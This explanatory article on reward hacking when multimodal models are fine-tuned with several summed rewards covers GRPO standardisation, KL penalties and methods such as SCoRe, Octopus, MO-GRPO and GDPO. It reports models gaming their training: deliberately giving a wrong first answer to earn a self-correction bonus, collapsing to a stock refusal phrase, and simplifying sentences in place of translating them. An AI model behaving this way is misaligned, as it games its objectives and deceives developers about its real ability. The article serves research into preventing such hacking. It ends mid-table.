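# Reward hacking when multimodal models are fine-tuned on several objectives, and the use of adaptive weights and KL penalties against it

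## How several rewards are combined when a multimodal model is fine-tuned

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking is a rise in the score that training maximises without a matching gain in what the developers wanted that score to measure. The problem is older than multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one kind of data, mostly images and text. Developers often fine-tune such a model on several objectives, such as answering questions about a picture correctly, formatting the answer so that a program can read it, marking the relevant part of the picture, and perhaps checking its own work. Each objective has its own reward, and the training procedure adds the rewards together. The model can therefore raise the total through whichever reward is easiest to increase, while the ability the developers care about stagnates or declines. Researchers have tried to prevent this with weights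 that change during training, and with a penalty for moving away from the original model whose strength is adjusted according to the rewards.

### One training step

Much of the multimodal work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a text-only model that solves mathematics problems. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. This saves the memory that the second network would occupy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

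*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on some 2,100 geometry problems and sampled eight responses to each, compared with 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. A verifier, a program or model that decides whether an output earns a reward, scores every response on every objective. If a multiple-choice question shows a triangle with two angles marked and asks for the third, the verifier can extract the chosen option and compare it with the key. To check format, it only needs to look for the tags that should enclose the answer.

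The scores then have to become one number. The rule for this is the aggregation, and usually it is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the n objectives, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that the developer normally fixes before training. *VIG* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning about images, uses weights of 0.1 for format, 1.0 for a correct answer and 1.0 for a measure of how much the reasoning depends on the image and not just on the preceding text. *Look Before You Reason* (2026) combines an answer reward with a format reward and a small bonus, meant only as weak shaping, for drawing a readable box on the image.

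Adding the rewards together loses information about how a response earned its total. With equal weights, a right answer in broken format and a wrong answer in perfect format both total 1, and the rest of the training step cannot distinguish them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that training treats two responses in a group identically if their weighted sums are equal, even if their individual rewards differ.

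In an example with eight responses to the triangle question, each reward is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format.

| Responses | Answer | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | kept | 1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | right | broken | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| 4 to 7 | wrong | kept | 0.1 | −0.72 |
| 8 | wrong | broken | 0.0 | −0.96 |

The last column is what training actually uses. A response's advantage is the distance of its total from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

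A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

The mean here is 0.4125 and the standard deviation is 0.431, so the two best responses get (1.0 − 0.4125) / 0.431 = 1.36. Dividing by the standard deviation is called group standardisation. The ranking it produces in this group is sensible, because a right answer in broken format scores far above a wrong one in good format, and good format adds about 0.23 whether the answer is right or wrong.

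The update raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in responses with a negative advantage. Every token in a response carries the same advantage. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) criticises this because tokens that describe the picture and tokens that reason from it should be credited by different standards. Giving every token the same advantage also matters for reward hacking, because when a response earns a positive advantage through format alone, training reinforces its misreading of the angles along with its correct use of tags.

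In full, GRPO maximises the average, over all responses and their tokens, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β·D(π‖π₀)

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current model, π, divided by its probability under the version of the model that sampled the responses. Clipping keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, so once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction set by the advantage, moving it further does not increase the training objective. Some developers use unequal bounds, such as the range of 0.8 to 1.28 in *Look Before You Reason*.

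The term after the minus sign is the KL penalty. It charges the model for departing from a reference model, π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(o)·log(π(o)/π₀(o)),

with the sum running over all possible outputs o. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts more probability on outputs to which π₀ gives little. Nobody can compute that sum over every possible response, so *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is 0.19. Had the reference model given it only 0.01, the estimate would be 2.93. The KL coefficient β sets the price of such departures, at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01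 in *Look Before You Reason*.

PPO-style training commonly subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO subtracts it from the objective afterwards, so the penalty is not standardised with the rewards. Under GRPO, multiplying every reward weight by ten therefore changes neither the advantages nor the balance between reward and penalty; only β shifts that balance. When all eight total rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty acts on the model.

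### Why the size of a small bonus can drop out

In the table, the small weight on format had the effect a developer would expect, but this changes when the answers are all equally correct or equally wrong. Suppose the triangle question is too hard, all eight answers are wrong, and only one response follows the format. That response gets a total reward of 0.1, and the other seven get 0. Its advantage is then 2.65, nearly double that of a correct, well-formatted answer in the table.

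The arithmetic is short. Let a group of G responses have only two reward levels, a and a + d, with d greater than zero, and let k responses earn the higher one, where k is at least 1 and less than G. The group's mean is a + dk/G. A response at the higher level lies d(G−k)/G above the mean, and one at the lower level lies dk/G below it. The average squared distance from the mean is d²k(G−k)/G², so the standard deviation is d√(k(G−k))/G. Dividing the distances by it removes d:

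advantage at the higher level = √((G−k)/k)

advantage at the lower level = −√(k/(G−k))

If one response in a group of eight earns a bonus (k = 1, G = 8), its standardised reward is √7, or 2.65, and that of each other response is −1/√7, or −0.38. These values are the same for a bonus of 0.5, where the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.165, as for a bonus of 0.01, where they are 0.00125 and 0.0033. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives this pair of values for text-only models with rewards of 0 and 1. The result also holds for any two different reward levels, because standardisation cancels both the zero point and the unit of the reward.

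Some implementations divide the squared distances by G−1 instead of G, which changes 2.65 and −0.38 to 2.47 and −0.35. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only models, evidently uses G−1, since it reports advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 for two responses with totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, where division by G would give −1 and 1. Many programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens a bonus whose spread is no larger than the constant. Even with these details, a weight of 0.01 does not generally mean one hundredth of the influence. It does when there is a third reward level well away from the other two, as in the table, where the gap between right and wrong answers set the standard deviation and the format bonus was small relative to it.

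Li and colleagues show that, for 0/1 rewards and without the KL penalty, GRPO's clipped objective equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average clipped ratio of the right responses and that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one response in eight is right and 0.5 when four are, so the evenly split group has more weight overall, even though the single right response in the other group has an advantage of 2.65. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the weights would be 0.11 and 0.25, so standardisation raises the lopsided group's weight from 44% to 66% of the even group's. The change is much bigger for a format bonus in a group of wrong answers. Without standardisation, the bonus would enter at its own small scale. With it, a bonus earned by one response in eight has exactly the same weight as one right answer among seven wrong ones.

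In their work on multimodal geometry, Li and colleagues argue that near-unanimous groups are especially common when a question includes an image, since a model can fail by misreading the picture as well as by reasoning badly. They also argue that the small standard deviation of these groups gives them too much weight. They therefore share one standard deviation among questions of similar difficulty, which raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 56.9% with ordinary GRPO to 59.2%. This moderate gain fits their explanation, though the method concerns the weighting of questions more than the balance between objectives.

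The same cancellation can also weaken the effect of a reward that is far too large. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress-tested models that take in images and text with a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. By the formula, these two levels give no stronger a training signal than levels of 0 and 1, despite being six points apart. A judge model classed 48 to 53% of the outputs as reward hacking under GRPO, depending on the model's size, and 67 to 68% under RLOO, a method that compares each response with the average of the others. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its normalisation within the group. This can only be part of the explanation, because DAPO, a GRPO variant that standardises in the same way but clips differently, reached 67.2% on the smallest model and 45.5% on one four times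 as large.

### Proxy reward, true reward and hacking

The number that training maximises is the proxy reward. What the developers want is the true reward, which the proxy only approximates and which appears nowhere in the formulas above. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the relation between the two precise. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, here the model itself with a given set of parameters. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward of policy π and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

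J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that the proxy ranks π′ higher and the true reward ranks π higher.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom equally, but not the kitchen, is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on it while being worse for the owner.

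A weighted sum can easily fail this test. Suppose the developers of the geometry model care only about correct answers. One version answers 60% of questions correctly and keeps the format half the time. Another answers 55% correctly and always keeps the format. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, their average totals are 0.590 and 0.595, so the less accurate version scores higher on the proxy even though both verifiers work correctly. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for text-only models. It treats the aggregated reward as the proxy and defines hacking as a property of the aggregate, not of any single reward.

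Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and what matters is whether training actually moves the model from something like π to something like π′. Reward hacking as an event is this movement, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold that suits fine-tuning well. It counts the result as hacking when the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy had. For a fine-tuned model, the natural base policy is the model before fine-tuning.

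Measuring reward hacking requires a stand-in for the true reward. For geometry problems, accuracy on held-out questions is good enough. For open-ended answers about images, Yao and colleagues use a much larger multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as a judge, which they describe as a stronger signal than the training rewards but not a perfect ground truth. Any mistakes such a judge makes also affect the reported rate of hacking.

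### What "collapse" refers to

Papers on reward hacking often use the word "collapse", but with different meanings. In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use "model collapse" for a loss of accuracy. They train a multimodal model to answer a question and then check its own answer, and the accuracy of the initial answers drops sharply when a successful correction earns a higher reward than a correct first answer. Elsewhere, "model collapse" refers to the unrelated decay of models trained on their own outputs.

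Template collapse is a loss of dependence on the input. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the model responds to image after image with a stock refusal at most 20 tokens long. *RAGEN-2* (2026) distinguishes how varied a model's reasoning is on one input from how much it depends on that input, and uses "template collapse" only for reasoning that stays varied but loses the dependence. Such a model produces differently worded boilerplate each time. This is harder to spot than a single repeated refusal because entropy, the usual measure of variety during training, stays high, whereas it would fall for the repeated refusal.

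For image generators, the word commonly refers to a loss of variety, where a model that once drew many different scenes for a prompt now draws nearly the same one every time. Each picture may still be good, so a reward that scores pictures one at a time may not reflect the loss.

Training can also break down. Liu and colleagues describe a partial training collapse in a text-only mathematics run, where the correctness reward began to decline after about 400 steps. They use the same word, "collapse", when different combinations of rewards produce the same advantage, which can happen while the model is still performing well. A model can keep earning a high reward even after losing its other abilities. Under the refusal reward of Yao and colleagues, for example, a model that answered every harmless question about a photograph with the same prescribed phrase would score the maximum.

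## How a fixed reward for self-correction teaches deliberate mistakes

A model that checks its own work has to correct its wrong answers and leave its right ones alone. Wang and colleagues, who developed the training method AdaPO, study this with a two-step task. The model first answers a question about an image, such as a geometry problem with a diagram. The researchers then tell it that "there might be an error in the solution" and ask for an evaluation and a final answer. They use the same prompt whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge whether its answer needs changing.

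Without special training, a model usually answers less accurately on its second attempt than on its first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's second answers scored lower on seven of the eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 71.9%.

A pair of answers, called a trajectory, can be one of four types, where 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one: 0→1 (a successful correction), 1→1 (a right answer kept), 1→0 (a right answer changed to a wrong one) and 0→0 (both answers wrong). The developer assigns a reward to each type, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole trajectory, including the tokens of the first answer. The most important choice is whether 0→1 or 1→1 should earn more, since both end with the right answer.

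### The fixed-reward experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO under each of the two reward orderings and tracked its accuracy on validation questions. When a correction earned more than a kept answer, the accuracy of the model's first answers collapsed. They attribute this to the model learning to answer wrongly on purpose to collect the higher reward for a correction. When a kept answer earned more, the model became conservative, and its second answers were hardly better than its first.

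The collapse is reward hacking even though the verifier makes no errors and every corrected answer is correct. The problem is the size of the reward for a correction.

The experiment is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues do not state the reward values for either run or mention any repeats, so it is unclear how large the gap between the rewards must be to cause the collapse, or how reliably the collapse occurs. The fall in first-answer accuracy also does not establish that the mistakes were deliberate, because a model that had become worse at geometry could produce a similar curve. "Deliberate" here means that the model could have given the right answer, and that training has made a wrong one more likely because of the reward that follows. It need not imply anything like human intention.

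### Why shrinking the bonus may not help

The incentive to make deliberate mistakes is clearest on a question the model can already answer reliably. Suppose correcting a wrong answer earns 1.0, keeping a correct one earns 0.75, and any trajectory that ends wrong earns 0. The model then earns 0.25 more by writing a wrong answer and correcting it than by answering correctly from the start, and no other part of the reward offsets the difference.

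The model can learn to make deliberate mistakes from accidental ones. If it gets the first answer right 95% of the time, about a third of all groups of eight trajectories will contain at least one wrong first answer (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). Suppose the model makes and corrects a mistake in one trajectory and keeps its right first answer in the other seven. The group has only two reward levels, so the corrected trajectory gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update makes the wrong first answer more likely along with its correction. If four of the eight trajectories contain a corrected mistake, they get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. If seven do, the remaining one gets −2.65. The rewards stop reinforcing the pattern only when all eight trajectories start with a mistake, because their rewards are then equal.

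Shrinking the bonus by rewarding a kept answer with 0.99 changes nothing in these groups, because standardisation removes the size of the gap between two reward levels. Standardisation can even reverse the incentive. Suppose the model recovers from a deliberate mistake only 95% of the time. The mistake then earns 0.95 on average, less than the 0.99 for honesty, so a model that maximised the average reward would be honest.

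GRPO still favours the mistake. In a group with seven honest trajectories, an eighth that errs and recovers gets an advantage of +2.65, while one that errs and fails to recover gets −2.65. With a 95% chance of recovery, the average advantage of erring is 0.95 × 2.65 − 0.05 × 2.65 = 2.38. Standardisation gives a gain of 0.01 the same weight as a loss of 0.99, so GRPO favours the mistake whenever the model recovers more than half the time.

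A smaller bonus does help when the same group also contains a failure, because the failure widens the spread of rewards and the bonus stays small after normalization. Suppose a group has six kept answers, one correction and one trajectory that ends wrong. With a reward of 0.75 for a kept answer, the correction gets an advantage of 1.15 and each kept answer gets 0.23. With 0.99, the advantages are 0.40 and 0.37, which removes almost all of the preference for the correction. But failures become rarer as the model improves, so this protection is weakest on the questions where the model could most easily make a mistake and then correct it.

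### A worked example from another model

In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the mistakes are deliberate. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which also takes images and text as input, to write both answers in a single response, separated by a special marker. The reward was 1.0 for correcting a wrong first answer, 0.75 for keeping a correct one, 0 when both answers were wrong, and −0.25 for changing a correct answer to a wrong one. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises rewards in the same way but clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's.

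Reward hacking appeared after about 200 training steps. In the published example, lines AB and AC are in the ratio 2:5, AC is 25, and the model has to find AB. It correctly calculates that AB is 10, checks the result, and identifies option B, but then puts D in the answer box. After the self-correction marker, it repeats the calculation, puts B in the box, and earns the full reward of 1.0.

The model had written down the right answer just before submitting a wrong one, so the error in that response was not a genuine mistake. One printed response does not show how common the behaviour was. Ding and colleagues also report that the behaviour made training unstable and eventually damaged the model's reasoning more generally, not just its first answers.

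Ding and colleagues attribute this reward scheme to *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025), but the formulas there rank the outcomes differently. *SRPO* gives 0.5 for a right first answer. It then adds 0.25 if the model keeps a right answer, adds 0.5 if the model corrects a wrong one, and subtracts 0.25 if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Leaving aside the rewards for format and length, keeping a right answer therefore earns 0.75 in total and correcting a wrong one earns 0.5. Giving the initial 0.5 for a right second answer instead of a right first answer produces exactly the four values that Ding and colleagues used. With that change, making a deliberate mistake and correcting it earns 0.25 more than answering correctly both times, whereas in *SRPO* it earns 0.25 less.

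The SRPO results also cast some doubt on the claim that a model stops learning when kept answers receive more reward than corrected ones. Wan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 10,000 examples of reflection before reinforcement learning. Removing the reward for keeping or correcting answers lowered the average over five benchmarks from 53.5% to 52.0%, so this part of the reward apparently helped, even though kept answers received more in total. The gain is small, however, and a benchmark average does not show whether the model became better at correcting itself or only at answering. When Ding and colleagues ran SRPO on Qwen3-VL-8B with 16 responses per question, it averaged 68.3%, slightly below the 69.1% of ordinary GRPO.

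### What equal rewards do

Giving the same reward for correcting an answer as for keeping a correct one removes the incentive to make mistakes. If all eight trajectories in a group end correctly, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. A mistake that the model later corrects is still not penalized, but it no longer earns extra reward.

Equal rewards give the model little reason to learn correction as a separate skill, because it can raise its reward just as well by improving its first answer and then repeating it. When Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of trajectory the same fixed reward, average accuracy over their eight benchmarks was 55.1% for first answers and 53.8% for second answers. They report that the model tended to keep its first answer, which is the simpler pattern to learn. Since accuracy fell, the changes it did make were harmful on balance.

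Ding and colleagues saw much the same when they rewarded only the correctness of the second answer. Accuracy before and after the marker stayed nearly identical throughout training. They attribute this to the use of a single reward for the final outcome, which does not distinguish answering correctly at once from correcting a mistake. They also found that successful corrections are very rare to begin with. To make a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained for reasoning reconsider, they added "Wait" to its responses, but it turned at most 0.3% of its answers from wrong to right. Training with a prompt that encouraged self-correction raised the share only to just under 1%. If a group contains no successful correction, training has none to reinforce, whatever its reward. The same shortage could explain part of the stagnation that Wang and colleagues found when kept answers received more reward.

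### SCoRe's two stages

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier remedy, SCoRe, which trains one model to answer text-only mathematics and coding problems twice without outside feedback. Kumar and colleagues wanted to stop the model from learning to leave its first answer unchanged, which is a different problem from the reward hacking that Wang and colleagues say SCoRe mitigates. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. Kumar and colleagues argue that the reward does not favour correction, because a model can do equally well on the training questions by learning to correct itself or by perfecting its first answer and keeping it.

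SCoRe tries to separate the first and second answers before training them together. In Stage I, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore has to increase its reward by revising answers of roughly the original quality. The KL coefficient for the first answer is 0.1 in the mathematics experiments and 0.25 in the coding experiments, in addition to a general coefficient of 0.01.

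In Stage II, both answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and only the general KL penalty remains. The second answer also receives a progress bonus,

b = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correctness rewards of the two answers and α is 10. A correction therefore brings a bonus of 10, spoiling a right answer costs 10, and a second answer that is as right or wrong as the first gets no bonus.

These rewards need not encourage deliberate mistakes, because SCoRe credits each answer separately, even though a correction earns a total of 11 over both answers and keeping a correct answer earns only 2. The table compares SCoRe's Stage II rewards with those of the two schemes for multimodal models, leaving out format, length and KL terms.

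| Trajectory | Ding and colleagues, whole response | Wan and colleagues, whole response | SCoRe, first answer | SCoRe, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 11 |
| 1→1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −10 |
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In SCoRe, a wrong first answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, regardless of the second answer. The bonus of 10 reinforces only the tokens of the second answer, so the model learns to correct mistakes but gains nothing from making them.

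A variation that Kumar and colleagues tried fits this explanation. They counted 80% of the second answer's reward towards the first answer and lowered α to 1. A right first answer that the model keeps is then credited with 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and a wrong one that it corrects with 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The right first answer still gets more reward, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. With α at 10, the right first answer would still get 1.8, but the corrected mistake would get 8.8. The large bonus is therefore safe only if it does not count towards the first answer, and under GRPO it does count, because one advantage covers both answers.

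SCoRe's results were a clear advance for 2024. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% on its first answers to 41.4% on its second before SCoRe training, but rose from 60.0% to 64.4% after it. Most of the change came from keeping right answers. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one dropped from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer grew only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 53.7% to 56.7% between its two answers before training, and from 52.4% to 64.6% after.

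Both stages contributed. Without Stage I, the gain from the first answer to the second on MATH shrank from 4.4 to 2.2 percentage points, and without the progress bonus it shrank to 2.6. Later researchers have mostly kept the method unchanged. Wang and colleagues and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) both set α to 10 and the KL coefficients to 0.1 and 0.01 when reimplementing SCoRe for comparison.

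The strong KL penalty does not suit every model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that adding it made training collapse for small text-only models, with the reward falling to zero. The paper suggests this happens because a small model's second answer overlaps heavily with its first, so a penalty meant to keep the first answer from changing also keeps the second from improving.

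### Separating the answers in a multimodal model

After their model had learned to make deliberate mistakes, Ding and colleagues used a two-stage method, Octopus, that is similar to SCoRe. In the first stage, they mask the first answer so that the reward updates only the tokens after the marker, and they apply a KL penalty to keep the first answer near the reference model. Because corrections are scarce, they also recombine responses. Eight responses to a question supply eight first answers and eight second answers, which make 64 possible pairs. From these they select a training group of 16 that balances right and wrong outcomes and gives priority to corrections.

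This stage uses the same self-correction reward that had led to hacking, now with a weight of 0.9 beside 0.1 for format. This time the gap between first and second answers widened gradually, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was learning to correct itself. The comparison supports the idea that deliberate mistakes arise when the reward for a correction also reinforces the wrong answer before it. However, it does not isolate the effect of masking, because the KL penalty and the recombined responses changed at the same time.

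The second stage removes the KL penalty and unmasks the first answer only if both answers are right or both are wrong. After a successful correction, the first answer stays masked because the positive reward would otherwise make the mistake more likely. The finished model averaged 71.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 62.2% before training and 70.7% for GSPO with 16 responses per question. Leaving out the first stage lowered the result to 69.8%. The advantage over GSPO is only one point, so the contrast between the two training runs with the same self-correction reward is stronger evidence for separating the answers.

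### One schedule for every question

Wang and colleagues object to staged training because it puts every question on the same schedule. Suppose that, at the start of Stage I, the model answers one question correctly in all eight attempts and another in only one of eight. There is almost nothing to correct on the easy question, yet the model must practice correction on it for the whole stage. The hard question may still need that practice when Stage II begins. No single switching point suits both questions, and the mismatch grows if the model learns some questions much faster than others.

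The objection is plausible, but it applies less to SCoRe's second stage than to its first, because the second stage's progress bonus already depends on what happens in each trajectory. On a question the model always gets right, the bonus is zero for keeping the answer and heavily negative for spoiling it, while on a harder question it strongly rewards a correction. However, SCoRe cannot change the length of Stage I, or the strength of its KL penalty, for individual questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest merging the two stages, mainly to avoid running training twice. AdaPO uses a single stage and sets the rewards for each question from the model's current error rate on it.

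## Why a sum of rewards favours the easiest objective

The deliberate mistakes arose because one reward gave a higher score for a correction than for a right first answer. Training can also go wrong when each reward is sensible on its own, because of how they are added up. One reward can dominate the sum because its scores vary more than the others, or because the model can earn it more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models, but multimodal training often sums and standardises rewards in the same way.

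### The reward with the widest spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how strongly each reward steers GRPO. In a large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. For uncorrelated rewards this reduces to σᵢ/σ. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has one of √26, or 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward determines the update almost alone.

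A reward's influence depends on its spread within the group, not its average. If all eight responses earn the format reward, every total rises by the same amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean. One reward can dominate without causing harm. In the triangle example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the advantage has a correlation of 0.995 with correctness and −0.05 with format, which is roughly what the developer intended. Dominance becomes a problem when the less important reward varies more.

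Ichihara and colleagues produced this situation in machine translation, with text-only models of about three billion parameters. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for translation accuracy. The other was jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read and varied more during training. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case it simplified an English sentence instead of translating it, and the output scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, a judge not used in training, rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. The training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, the same as in *DeepSeekMath*, so a penalty of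 ordinary strength did not prevent the hacking.

Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately before adding:

A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ in the group) / (standard deviation of rᵢ in the group)

With K uncorrelated rewards, each reward now has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two rewards. Llama's accuracy score rose slightly to 0.66, its readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time. In the Chinese experiment, only 5.6% of outputs were in another language.

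In one test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and kept them fixed. This prevented the hacking about as well as MO-GRPO did, so having a reasonable scale seems to matter more than recomputing the scale for every group. In another test, they corrected the Chinese readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in other languages. Ordinary GRPO then produced only 1.2% non-Chinese outputs, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the damage therefore depended on a flaw in the readability reward, which training exploited because the rewards' scales were mismatched.

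The effect also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear trade-off under GRPO. Its readability rose from 0.66 to 0.69 while its accuracy stayed at 0.68.

A reward with a wide spread may carry little information. In a simulated choice among 50 actions, Ichihara and colleagues used three rewards that reflected the same underlying values but had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, although they indicated the best action more reliably.

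Mismatched scales also occur outside translation. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting score between 0 and 1 with a measure of a language model's certainty, whose scale depends on the vocabulary. When the method added the two rewards before standardising them, the certainty reward outweighed the voting score in the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

### What equal influence costs

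MO-GRPO removes deliberate differences in scale along with accidental ones. Multiplying a reward by 0.1 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.1, so the weight cancels during standardisation. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a problem when objectives differ in importance, and suggest applying weights after standardisation.

| Response | GRPO, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Separate standardisation, equal weights | Separate standardisation, then weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
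|---|---|---|---|
| right answer, format kept | 1.36 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| right answer, format broken | 1.13 | −0.44 | 0.99 |
| wrong answer, format kept | −0.72 | −0.20 | −0.64 |
| wrong answer, format broken | −0.96 | −2.51 | −0.87 |

With equal weights, a right answer in the wrong format scores below a wrong answer in the right format. This happens because only two of the eight responses break the format, and standardisation gives rare failures a large penalty. Applying the weights after standardisation restores the intended order.

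GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies the weights after standardising each reward within the group. It then sums the weighted rewards and standardises the result over the whole batch of questions. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge. In a group of eight wrong answers where only one follows the format, the format bonus gives that response an advantage of 0.1 × 2.65 = 0.26 before the batch step, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. The weight therefore still limits the format bonus on questions where no response is correct.

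Liu and colleagues separated the rewards for a different reason. They wanted to preserve the distinctions that GRPO loses by adding the rewards first. If one of two responses earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GDPO gives them advantages of ±1.41 before the batch step, compared with ±0.71 if they differ in only one reward. *BalCapRL* uses a variant of GDPO for image captioning for the same reason.

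*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) also standardises rewards separately, in a multimodal model that distinguishes visually similar categories. It argues that the format reward quickly reaches its maximum and then dominates the total, diluting the accuracy reward. However, a reward can make up most of the total and still have little influence. Once every response in a group keeps the format, the format reward has no effect on the advantages under either method. If one response in eight breaks the format, separate standardisation with equal weights gives that response a penalty of 2.65, which can make the format reward more influential than it was in the sum.

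GDPO improved results in text-only training. Over five runs in which Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but produced no correctly formatted outputs. Removing that division doesn't change the relative influence of the rewards, because the division scales them all equally.

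But under GDPO the model still learned the easier objective first. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to solve mathematics problems correctly and in at most 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more fully under GDPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. In a similar experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Both rewards were either 0 or 1, so a difference in units cannot explain this.

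### An easy reward against a hard one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues explain the preference for easy rewards with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses one of three actions for each question. The first earns nothing. The second, which could be a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary reward with probability η. The third, a worked solution, earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, or else nothing.

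The number η measures how compatible the two objectives are, and ρ how reliably the worked solution succeeds. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the primary task is not even very hard:

| Outcome | Bare guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|
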